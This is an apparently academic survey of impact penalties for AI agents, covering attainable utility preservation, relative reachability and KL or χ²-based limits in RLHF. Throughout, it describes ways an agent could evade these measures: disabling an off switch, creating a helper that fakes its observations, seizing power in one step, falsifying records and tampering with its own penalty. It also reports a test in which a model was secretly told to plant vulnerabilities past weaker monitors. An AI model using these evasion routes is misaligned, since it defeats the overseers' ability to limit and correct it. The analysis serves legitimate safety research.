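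Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent could reach its goal by disabling its off switch. With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when either measure counted only losses, and left it alone when the measure also counted gains. They also noted that counting gains makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

Counting gains is not enough if the penalty compares an action only with doing nothing for one step. In an example from Turner and colleagues, people will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent is running. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty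 is 1 instead of 250. An inaction rollout corrects this by assuming that the agent stays idle after the current step. The agent would then still be running if it had disabled the switch and would be shut down if it had not, so the penalty is large.

### What the experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and a simpler measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Each agent learned over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the best possible behavior, and 0 meant the unsafe behavior that the grid was built to expose.

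The clearest difference came from the grid in which the agent has to push a box aside. Without a penalty the agent scored 0, because the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. The simpler measure also scored 0 with every baseline, because it gives both routes the maximum penalty. Even on the safe route, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, since pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1, because a box in a corner rules out many more states and goals than the safe route does.

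They also found a way to avoid offsetting without the stepwise baseline. If the discount factor γ is 1 and only losses count, the agent incurs no penalty for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, since it could put the vase back, so it gains nothing by doing so. The version that counts gains penalizes the rescue, and with inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt.

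These results depend on a generous method of choosing the weight. For each penalty in each grid, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers really wanted. Impact penalties are meant for designers who can't write that measure down, so the results show that a good weight existed but not that such designers could have found it.

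Turner and colleagues used five grids, each with one possible side effect. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps. Completing the task earned 1 point, and causing the side effect carried a 2-point penalty that the agent never saw. The researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, so none contained information about crates, people or vases.

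The agent that learned entirely by trial and error still avoided the side effects in every grid except the one with the off switch, where it compared only one step ahead. Five random goals were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that if the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Turner told AXRP that the only explanation available in 2019 was the intuition that an agent that dies can't pursue any goal and one that becomes faster can pursue most goals better. Turner and others later tried to explain this formally in a paper on why optimal policies tend to seek power.

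The penalty's weight, λ, has a simple upper limit. Reaching the task's goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale it is divided by, so finishing the task scores 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes. Useful weights in these grids therefore lie between 0 and 1, whichever random goals are chosen. This is an advantage over penalties whose weight has no natural range.

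In 2020, Turner and others tested the method in SafeLife, a larger and more complicated game environment. Turner told the AXRP podcast that a single auxiliary goal was enough there, even though its design used no information about which side effects mattered. The penalized agent sometimes earned more reward on its task than an agent without a penalty. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that the method "scales to complex environments".

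These results are good evidence that an agent doesn't need a list of side effects to avoid them, but much weaker evidence about strong optimizers. The agents in the early grids either filled in a table of values or planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of a tiny world. SafeLife is harder, but it is still a game, and no agent in any of these tests could persuade a person or build another AI.

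### Whose abilities

When a robot breaks a vase, the vase's owner can no longer put flowers in it. On AXRP, Filan told Turner that side effects seem bad because people lose abilities, and asked why the penalty measures the robot's abilities instead. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are easy to list, unlike a person's. The robot's abilities are also linked to people's, because if people can still correct the robot, and it can still do what they want, then they can't have lost too much.

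The penalty misses people's loss of an ability when the AI keeps that ability itself. Suppose an AI changes the locks on a hospital and keeps the only key. It can still do everything it could do before, so its attainable utility doesn't change, even though nobody else can get in. Turner acknowledged that a robot's abilities don't always match ours, giving the example of a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than a person.

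Recent work addresses this problem. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, and instead develops safety conditions about harm to the people in the agent's care. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) bases the AI's objective on what humans could achieve across many possible goals, so the AI doesn't need to know which goals people actually have. But it does need a model of how people would behave if they had each goal and how their actions would affect the world, which is the part Turner did not know how to measure. The hospital case suggests that the penalty needs this model, even though including it makes the penalty much harder to compute.

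### Back to the hurricanes

In the hurricane case from Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, an ability measure can distinguish hurricanes the agent aims from hurricanes that ordinary cooling moves at random, because an ability is an expectation over whatever the agent can't predict.

For example, in the doubling map, suppose the 31st digit decides whether a storm hits the coast, nobody knows its value, and the agent has one chance to change it. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 if the storm hits, and the other gives 1 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves the digit alone, flips it or replaces it with a coin toss, it can expect a reward of 0.5 on each goal. If it sets the digit to 1, it can expect 1 on the first goal and 0 on the second. Each expected reward changes by 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The scale is also 1, so steering the storm has a scaled penalty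 of 1, while flipping or randomizing the digit has a penalty of 0.

The result changes if the agent can still redirect the storm later. Both of its abilities are then 1 whether or not it has already steered the storm, so steering has no penalty. At the last moment, when the agent can no longer redirect the storm, doing nothing leads to the same landfall. Under stepwise inaction, the agent can therefore steer a hurricane into a city without a penalty at any step. An inaction rollout would register the steering, but only if the simulation ran past landfall. The planning agents in the 2019 grids looked nine steps ahead.

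The storm must also affect at least one of the auxiliary goals. Turner asked Filan what would happen in the weather cases if the only auxiliary goal were for the agent to stay switched on. A storm that destroys other countries but leaves the data center running would not affect this goal much. Filan replied that choosing auxiliary goals means choosing what matters in the world. If that choice differs too much from what people care about, either every realistic action counts as high-impact or the harmful ones don't.

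Krakovna similarly worried that most random goals in the real world would concern things nobody cares about, like the positions of air molecules. An agent cannot keep every state reachable in a chaotic world, but it may still be able to keep options open, such as having a vase. That depends on a good set of auxiliary goals, which Krakovna thought would be easier to find than a full account of human values.

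Turner considered much of this a misunderstanding. In Turner's proposal for real-world agents, auxiliary goals score what the agent observes, so designers don't need to describe the world's state. Whatever the goals are, an agent that becomes much more powerful gets better at nearly all of them. This is a good argument about power, but it doesn't settle the hurricane case, because an agent that can already steer storms doesn't necessarily gain power by using one.

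### Power held by a helper

Armstrong objected that an agent can create a helper and let it hold the power. He was addressing Turner's first version of the measure, from 2018, in which auxiliary goals score sequences of actions and observations, and goals with shorter descriptions get more weight.

Suppose that on its first turn the agent creates a helper that pursues the agent's goal without restraint. The helper makes sure that the agent observes exactly what it would have observed if it had done nothing. For every auxiliary goal that rewards creating the helper, there is another of almost the same length that rewards some pointless action instead. The agent's later observations are the same either way, so when the measure adds up all the goals, creating the helper gets about the same penalty as the pointless action. Armstrong thought the fix was to use goals about the world itself, which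 would lead back to the long list of variables that he and Levinstein had proposed.

Naiff and Goel describe when an agent can avoid a penalty on changes in its abilities by creating a helper. Creating a helper doesn't get around a penalty on losing abilities, because the agent itself still has to keep them. It can get around a penalty on gaining abilities, which was meant to prevent power-seeking, because the helper can gain them instead. This works only if the agent doesn't control the helper, since otherwise the helper's powers would count as the agent's own, and if creating the helper doesn't carry a large penalty. Naiff and Goel report that these conditions are easy to meet.

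A measure based on relative reachability isn't safe either. It allows an agent to gain power, and Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent can cause great damage while keeping every state within its reach.

Turner's reply was intent verification, a rule that checks each action in a plan. The agent gets an extra penalty of 1.01 for any action that doesn't make it better able to achieve its goal than doing nothing would. The score for the goal is at most 1, so no plan containing such an action is worth following. The rule targets steps that serve only to get around the measure, such as setting up a helper to control the agent's observations. If the agent's actions are so coarse that a single one could carry out the whole scheme, the rule allows only the most effective action or no action. Creating a helper is less effective than taking over directly, so it gets the extra penalty,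 and taking over directly has a large ordinary penalty.

Armstrong doubted that the rule could distinguish a helper from honest restraint. An agent that takes care not to crush a baby while making coffee also makes less coffee. When broken into small enough steps, any plan short of the most extreme one contains steps that set back the goal. Turner answered that an agent that crushes a baby might get shut off, and that making one paperclip is better than making none, so the rule should allow gentle plans. Armstrong then imagined a machine that makes one paperclip and asks whether the agent using it is sure it doesn't want more. A safe agent should answer yes, even though that clearly means fewer paperclips.

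A commenter also pointed out that if an agent knows exactly how its environment works and could carry out its plan at any time, starting now makes it no better off than starting later. Intent verification would then make it wait until the last possible moment. Turner agreed that this would happen in such environments but expected them to be rare. Turner left open how many gentle plans pass the rule, and Armstrong's machine is a reason to worry that too few do. The rule tests whether restraint helps the agent reach its goal, but the restraint people want from a low-impact agent often doesn't help it do so.

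### Power the agent already has

An agent can also avoid the penalty without a helper if it is already close to having the power it needs. Suppose an AI could seize control of a power grid in a single step, and could attain a value of 100 on each auxiliary goal with the grid and 10 without it. If it takes the grid now, it can attain 100. If it waits one step, it can still take the grid next time, so with γ at 0.996 it can attain 99.6. The scaled penalty is 0.004, and at a weight of 0.67 it lowers the agent's score by less than 0.003. The off-switch calculation works the same way, but a rollout doesn't help here, because an idle agent can always take the grid one step later if the grid stays vulnerable.

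An agent that needs 500 steps to reach the same position incurs that small penalty on each step, for a total of about 1.3 before discounting, which exceeds the reward for a task worth 1. The penalty therefore restrains agents that need many steps but hardly affects an agent clever enough to find a short route. Measuring ability was meant to detect power-seeking before the agent used its power, but it does so best in the agents least capable of seizing power.

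The penalty is divided by what the agent can already achieve, so the same action is penalized less as the agent gains power. Suppose a robot that can make 10 widgets a day breaks a machine that makes 5 of them. Its abilities fall by half, so the scaled penalty is 0.5. If it owned factories that made 1,000 widgets a day, the scaled penalty for breaking the same machine would be 0.005. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide by the penalty of some mild action instead. This would avoid the problem if the mild action's effect didn't grow with the agent's power, but designers would have to choose that action well.

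This calculation compares each action with doing nothing, which is not an option in some environments. Turner gave AXRP the example of an agent moving down a branching tree, where every step closes off some branches. For simple environments, Turner suggested a default policy that keeps as much power as possible. This policy would go around the box instead of pushing it into a corner, but it would also take the sushi off the belt, and nobody would want such a policy in the real world. Turner also expects impact measures to work poorly whenever an agent has to make quick, irreversible choices that depend on what people want.

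### Choosing the weight while the system runs

Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel point out that this assumes the agent goes gradually from useless to harmful, with a safe and useful range in between. Designers might also fail to notice that they had left the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. Turner has become less hopeful because of competition. If many companies each had an AI with an adjustable limit on its impact, they would be under pressure to raise the limit little by little, and one would eventually go too far.

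One alternative to weighting the penalty is to rank the agent's objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five in strict order, with the ordinary task last. One of the four above it is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't observe everything, and its auxiliary goals can include keeping the off switch within reach. No task reward, however large, can outweigh a loss on a higher-ranked objective. But if doing nothing always has the lowest measured impact, the agent can pursue the task only through actions that tie with doing nothing. Other researchers, according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, keep the agent useful by putting the task first and reducing side effects only as far as a small allowed loss in performance permits.

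Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight during use. They keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but drop the Q-values, which are hard to calculate for a large AI system. In their place, they use scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. If qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty for action a is

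Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The system picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's rating of the action. After each action it receives the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 that records how bad the result was, and changes the weight λ by η(ℓ − α). α is the rate of violations the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one violation (ℓ = 1) raises the weight by 0.285 and each safe action (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to undo one violation.

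They prove that the average loss over the first T actions is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough that the system always chooses the default. The proof makes no assumption about what situations arise, and even an adversary could choose them. But it does assume that the default action is always harmless, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that the system observes each loss accurately. It doesn't assume that the overseers are any good. If their scores were noise, the weight would still rise after violations until the system fell back on the default often enough to meet the target. Better overseers make the system more useful at a given rate of violations. The extra term also shrinks slowly. If λ* were 10 and the system started at 0 with η at 0.3, the bound after 300 actions would still be 11 percentage points above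 the target.

The main test used 300 real software problems from GitHub. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security vulnerability in the most thorough one. The lowest-effort patch was the default. Ten instances of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project.

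Always using the thorough patch solved 29.0 percent of the problems and deployed a vulnerability in 55.0 percent, while always using the default solved 12.0 percent and deployed no vulnerabilities. With a target of 5 percent, the method deployed vulnerabilities in 5.0 percent of the problems and solved 14.3 percent. With a target of 25 percent, it deployed them in 21.0 percent and solved 19.7 percent.

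The violation rates follow the targets closely, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Ignoring them and using the thorough patch on a random 9 percent of problems would also have deployed vulnerabilities about 5 percent of the time, and would have solved about 13.5 percent of problems. Using it on a random 21 percent would have solved about 18.5 percent. The method solved only two to four more problems out of 300 than random choice would have, so most of the safety came from falling back on the default.

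Adjusting the weight did help when conditions changed. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through, the method stayed within about two points of its target, while a majority vote among overseers with an adjustable threshold went well over. Overman and Bayati also tested text-based adventure games in which players can lie, steal and betray. In one game, an unrestrained agent committed avoidable violations on 21.5 percent of steps. With a target of 10 percent, violations fell to 10.9 percent of steps and the reward fell from 54 to 49.

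Replacing Q-values with overseers' scores makes the penalty usable with current AI systems, but the penalty no longer measures what the agent is able to do. If no overseer considers whether an action increases the agent's power, the penalty won't reflect it. The system also has to detect each violation. In the software test, the researchers knew which patches contained a vulnerability because they had requested them, whereas a company using the method would have to find them itself. Overman and Bayati state that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run average and increases the penalty's weight only after the harm has happened.

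## What a limit on impact guarantees and what the task itself costs

An agent can use helpers, backup agents or unlisted variables to escape an impact measure that misses something. The best argument for limiting impact is that a measure that missed nothing would support a guarantee however capable the agent was. If designers could keep the total variation distance between the distributions of outcomes with and without the agent at or below some number ε, the agent could raise the probability of any catastrophe by at most ε, because total variation covers every event.

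### A guarantee that ignores the agent's intelligence

Let C be the catastrophe, P the probabilities with the agent and B the baseline probabilities. The proof takes two lines:

P(C) − B(C) ≤ max |P(A) − B(A)| ≤ ε,

so P(C) ≤ B(C) + ε.

The maximum runs over every event A, including C. The proof does not depend on the agent's goal, on how well it plans, or on whether anyone thought of C beforehand, whereas a list of forbidden harms covers only those someone thought to include.

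By the same reasoning, a limit on impact also limits the loss of anything people value, provided the value has upper and lower bounds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* measures a catastrophe by how far an agent lowers the world's value from a baseline toward that of a world unrelated to what people want. In the paper's grid example, the baseline is worth about 7.8 and the unrelated world 0, so an agent that undoes half of the benefit leaves about 3.9. Rewards in the grid lie between −1 and 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, so every possible future is worth between −10 and 10. A limit of ε on total variation therefore allows a loss of at most 20ε. With ε at 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2, which is far too small to count as a catastrophe in this grid.

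Outside the grid, 0.01 is a loose limit. With about eight billion people alive, raising the chance of human extinction by 0.01 adds 80 million expected deaths. Designers would need a much smaller ε for the guarantee to be reassuring about the worst outcomes.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The measure has to cover the catastrophe. Under coarse-graining, the limit applies only to events that the listed variables can describe. Suppose the list includes an alarm A, such as a sharp rise in recorded deaths, that usually accompanies the catastrophe. The limit then gives

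P(C) ≤ B(A) + ε + P(C without A).

Nothing bounds the last term, and a strong optimizer might raise it by falsifying the records.

The baseline also has to be safe. If the world without the agent has a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, the limit permits 30 percent plus ε. It also prevents the agent from lowering that chance by more than ε, so a tight limit would stop an AI from deflecting an asteroid. Where doing nothing is dangerous, as in a moving car, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts write a policy they know to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* expects the baseline to be good in realistic cases, because people have been improving the world for a long time and would continue to. That is plausible for the world as a whole, but much less so for a machine left running without a controller.

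Someone has to estimate both distributions, and total variation tolerates honest mistakes in the estimates well. If each estimate is within 0.02 of the true distribution in total variation, a measured total variation of 0.01 means a true one of at most 0.05. KL divergence gives no such bound. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, proves this with a small example. A trusted person never takes a certain action. An imitator trained on that person's behavior gives the action a tiny probability, and an agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the person's divergence from the imitator is tiny, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

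Mistakes that the agent can influence are worse. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the agent estimates its own penalty. If the program in effect defines the agent's prediction module as the output of a certain box, the agent could alter the box. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. They also suspect that an agent will try to change any goal that isn't an ordinary utility function, such as a penalty it calculates for itself.

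Finally, subtracting μR from the task score doesn't make the agent keep to a limit, because it will exceed any given level of impact if the reward is high enough. A limit on each task doesn't limit the total either. A hundred tasks that each raise the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 could together make it certain, and so could a hundred agents with one task each. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making such agents indifferent to one another, but they call this a patch. They warn that repeated patching ends when nobody can think of another flaw, which may be well before the design is safe.

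### The task draws on the same allowance

Even if all these conditions held, the limit would apply to the task as well as to catastrophes. If a task has a 0.001 chance of success without the agent, an agent limited to a total variation of 0.01 can raise that chance to at most 0.011.

Using KL divergence doesn't avoid this. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002 nats, guarantees an ε of 0.01. With 0.0002 nats, an agent could raise a fair coin's chance of heads from 50 to 51 percent.

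Useful work needs a much larger impact allowance. Under the lower bound that links impact to success, raising a task's probability of success from 0.001 to 0.9 takes at least 5.89 nats. An agent with that allowance could instead raise the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to about 48 percent. The table shows how far an agent could raise the probability of either event if it used its whole allowance on that event. The figures are invented for illustration.

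| Limit on KL divergence, in nats | Task with a default chance of 0.1% | Catastrophe with a default chance of 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.17% | 0.006% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
| 5.89 | 90% | 48% |

An agent that uses all 5.89 nats on the task has none left for an unrelated catastrophe. But the limit doesn't require the agent to use them on the task, and a badly chosen goal may reward the catastrophe more. Designers will also tend to set the limit too high. If the task's default chance is really 0.01, not the assumed 0.001, the agent needs only 3.82 nats to reach 0.9. The remaining 2.07 nats are enough to raise the chance of the unrelated catastrophe to about 18 percent.

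Other divergences do better. The χ² divergence (chi-squared) takes the ratio of the new probability to the old one, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages it over the baseline. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a lemma which implies that

P(C) ≤ √((1 + χ²) B(C)).

Raising the task's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 requires a χ² divergence of at least 809. With that allowance, the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe can rise to at most 2.8 percent. Total variation does worst, because the task requires an allowance of 0.899, which lets the catastrophe reach 90 percent. The measures differ because total variation ignores how unlikely an event was to begin with, while KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the factor by which its probability rises, and χ² depends on the factor itself.

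Cohen and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that maximizes reward under a limit on its total variation distance from a base policy. Even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the agent's reward. If the reward is badly chosen, those are the actions designers fear most. The ε in the guarantee is therefore both an upper bound and a realistic estimate of how far a strong optimizer would go.

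The advantage of χ² disappears if the task is as unlikely as the catastrophe. Suppose a disease had a one-in-a-million chance of being cured without the agent. Then, under any divergence, a limit loose enough to make the cure likely also allows a one-in-a-million catastrophe to become just as likely, because the calculation is the same for both. A limit on total impact can separate useful work from disaster only if the useful work was more likely to begin with.

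### Exempting the task

The obvious repair is to leave the task out of the calculation and limit everything else. KL divergence is well suited to this because of its chain rule. Let T record how the task turns out and let W be the rest of the world. Then

KL(P‖B) = KL(P_T‖B_T) + Σ P(t) × KL(P(W | t) ‖ B(W | t)).

The first term measures how far the agent has changed the odds of the task's result. The second measures how far the rest of the world differs from how it would be by default, given the same task result. If T records only success or failure, the first term is the minimum impact and the second is the excess impact. The designers can exempt the first term and limit only the second.

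Suppose they limit the divergence among successful outcomes to 0.0002 nats. The agent can now raise the probability of success as far as it is able, and the chance of a catastrophe given success, P(C | success), exceeds B(C | success) by at most 0.01. But this guarantee is conditional on success, so it doesn't prevent catastrophes from becoming more common as success does. Suppose a catastrophe accompanies one in ten of the rare default worlds in which somebody completes the task, perhaps because the usual method involves a dangerous pathogen. If the default success rate is 0.001, such accidents have a probability of one in 10,000. An agent that raises the success rate to 0.9 without changing the relative probabilities of successful outcomes raises the probability of such accidents to 9 percent and incurs no penalty.

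Armstrong and Levinstein proposed several exemptions of this kind before anyone had built an impact measure. In the simplest, the AI sits in a sealed box, so that people can't tell whether it is on, and sends out one message, O. If the start signal fails, another device sends a random message instead, so every message has some chance of going out in either case. The penalty then compares worlds in which the same message went out with and without the AI:

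R = max |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|,

where V_w is the list of coarse-grained variables, and X and ¬X mean that the start signal did or did not get through. An AI that copied itself onto other computers would leave differences that the message doesn't explain, and the penalty would register them.

The exemption is very large, however. A message of 100 characters chosen from 30 symbols carries up to 340 nats, and the AI can use all of them as it likes. If the message persuades its reader to start a war, the same words from the random device would have done so too, so the war adds nothing to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the method makes only the other routes safe and that the output itself could still be very dangerous.

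They next consider replacing the random device with something that writes sensibly, such as a person or a chatbot. A coherent message is then no longer evidence that the AI was on, but the AI's safest course is to imitate the chatbot perfectly. To get better work out of it, they condition on success, as in the stock market example, so that the penalty compares only worlds in which people announce that the advice was good. The AI then works as what they call a probability pump, picking the best advice that a random selector might have given.

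The designers use the announcement rather than the wealth because it is easier to define. Ordering an AI to bring about such an announcement would be dangerous, because the AI could force people to make it. Here the announcement only selects the comparison worlds, and in a world without the AI people have little reason to make it unless the advice was good. If people made it falsely in one in a thousand such worlds, an AI that forced a false announcement would add 6.9 nats to the part of the divergence that the designers limit.

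Having two AIs each supply one coordinate for a laser also exempts some effects from the penalty, because each AI is penalized only for its impact in worlds where the other is off. An AI that escaped, or hid something dangerous in its coordinate, would still incur a penalty because it would change those worlds too. But all effects that need both AIs are exempt, whether people want them or not.

Arbital objects that nobody has found a way to separate the proper consequences of a task from its side effects without saying which consequences are good. The size of the effect can't separate them, because an AI whose work makes a hostile AI less likely may change the future of whole galaxies and should still incur no penalty.

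Comparing an outcome with default successes handles some side effects correctly without any reference to values. Hospital incomes would fall no matter who cured cancer, so the fall adds nothing to the penalty. Hardly anyone paints cars with self-replicating machines, so an AI that did would incur a very large penalty. But the comparison gives the wrong result for radiation leaks from a nuclear plant. If one shutdown in ten releases radiation by default, an AI that releases it one time in ten incurs no penalty, while an AI that prevents every leak incurs a penalty of 0.11 nats. To reverse this, someone has to tell the system that leaks are bad.

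Arbital accepts that the distinction may depend on values, and suggests that an impact measure could still be useful if the designers listed the few further effects they wanted to allow. For the cancer cure, these might be people feeling healthier and more people being alive and using resources. Such a list is much shorter than a list of every possible harm, and leaving something off it usually makes the AI too cautious rather than too destructive. But an AI that plans across several tasks would benefit from influencing what its programmers put on the list.

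### Lowering the weight until something happens

Designers also have to set the weight μ in u − μR. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it is safe to start with a high μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. Nobody knows how large the steps should be, so after a million steps at which the AI does nothing, the next one could skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that the other usual ways of tuning μ have the same problem.

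Smaller steps reduce this danger only if a safe range exists. Suppose an AI can stay idle, carry out a modest plan that scores 0.6 with an impact of 100, or carry out a drastic plan that scores 1 with an impact of 200. The modest plan beats idleness once the penalty weight μ falls below 0.006, and the drastic plan beats the modest one once μ falls below 0.004. A designer who lowers μ from 0.0065 to 0.0035 in one step skips the safe range, but steps smaller than 0.002 would land in it.

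Now suppose that the modest plan scores only 0.3. It then beats doing nothing only at weights below 0.003, but the drastic plan beats doing nothing at weights below 0.005 and stays ahead of the modest plan at every lower weight. As the weight falls past 0.005, the AI switches from doing nothing to the drastic plan, and no weight makes it carry out the modest one. This happens whenever drastic plans score more per unit of impact than modest ones, which is likely if much of the impact is a fixed amount that comes with doing anything at all.

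Armstrong and Levinstein think that doing anything useful may have a very large impact. Once people can tell that the AI has done something, they will report it and comment on it, and this might affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole later development of AI. If the AI can predict these effects, even its smallest useful action has a high impact, and there may be no safe range.

A strict limit would do better here, because an AI that may not exceed an impact of 100 carries out the modest plan in both versions. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty's weight is mathematically the Lagrange multiplier of such a limit, so the right weight gives the same behavior as the limit. In the second version, however, no weight makes the AI choose the modest plan. The limit also has to apply to every plan the AI might follow, not to the average. If only the average counted, the AI could toss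 a coin to choose between idleness and the drastic plan. Its average impact would then be 100 and its average score 0.5, which is higher than the modest plan's 0.3.

Cohen and colleagues ran into this problem while training a language model to play a teacher, with a penalty for each word that departed from the original model. With a fixed penalty weight, the agent eventually found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They dropped the weight and built a network whose total KL divergence cannot exceed a set limit, whatever reward it finds.

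A KL penalty on a whole distribution at least makes the change gradual. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. It is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward for response y, not the impact. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The smaller the weight β, the faster this factor grows.

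Suppose that the reference policy achieves nothing 99 percent of the time, succeeds by ordinary means 1 percent of the time for a reward of 0.9, and succeeds by drastic means once in a million times for a reward of 1. The formula gives these results:

| Weight β | Achieves nothing | Succeeds by ordinary means | Succeeds by drastic means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 0.03% |
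| 0.02 | 0% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 31% | 69% |

The agent is both useful and fairly safe at weights between 0.1 and 0.02, so a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it has a good chance of stopping before the drastic plan becomes usual. But the designer gets little warning. At a weight of 0.1 the agent chooses the drastic plan about once in 3,700 attempts, which a modest number of tests would probably miss, and halving the weight from 0.02 to 0.01 makes the drastic plan usual instead of rare. The safe range is this wide only because ordinary success was 10,000 times more likely than drastic success under the reference policy, and because drastic success earned only a little more reward.

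### Staying close to a trusted policy

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that compared probabilities instead of single trajectories. Language model training already used something close to one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's judgments to score responses, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. A language model that maximizes the score alone may exploit errors in the reward model. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RLHF therefore typically subtracts from the score β times the language model's KL divergence from a reference policy, often the same model before this stage of training.

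The reference policy serves as the baseline, and the penalty compares the model's responses rather than states of the world. If the model affects the world only through its responses, the divergence between outcomes can't exceed the divergence between responses, so limiting the divergence between responses also limits impact. Developers have more practical experience with this penalty than with any other measure of its kind, and two studies from 2024 examined how far they could rely on it.

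Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, they prove, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as small as you like, while its true utility is no higher than the reference policy's.

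Suppose that the reference policy's reward exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t². A policy could raise the chance of a reward above one million from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1,000 to the average reward, with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above one billion to one in a million also adds at least 1,000, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. No fixed penalty weight prevents this, because a more extreme reward can always bring the same gain with less divergence.

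The probability guarantee still holds, because a policy that behaves oddly once in a million times changes the chance of any event by at most one in a million. But the average reward can be misleading even when the divergence is small. Kwa and colleagues note that putting an upper limit on the reward prevents this, and Armstrong and Levinstein had required such a limit on u for a similar reason. However, a stock-trading agent with a limited reward would ignore any gain or loss beyond the limit, and extremes matter a great deal in financial markets.

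If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, the result reverses, and true utility grows without limit as the designers weaken the penalty. Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real reward models by scoring 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these sequences 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.026, with a divergence of about 13 nats.

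This is reassuring for the reward models they tested, though no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also doubt that the errors are independent of the true utility, because earlier experiments found that too much optimization made responses worse even under a KL penalty. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

To avoid this weakness, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weigh large increases in probability more heavily. One member of the family is the logarithm of 1 + χ². The paper proves that under a fixed Rényi limit the average reward can't grow without bound if the reward has sub-Weibull tails. These tails can be heavier than exponential but are lighter than the 1/t² in the example above, so the proof doesn't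 cover cases that extreme.

Cohen and colleagues' 2024 study examines a reference policy that imitates trusted people. Their theorem shows that an agent can adopt simple behavior the imitator couldn't rule out while diverging little from the imitator. Suppose the imitator considers every program that might describe the people it has observed, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Take any program that fits the people's behavior so far, and add a rule that it switches to maximizing the reward once a certain event happens. If the event has never happened, the altered program fits the past as well as the original. If the rule takes 30 extra bits to write, the altered program has at least about a billionth of the original's weight. An agent that follows the rule after the event therefore has a divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, over its whole life.

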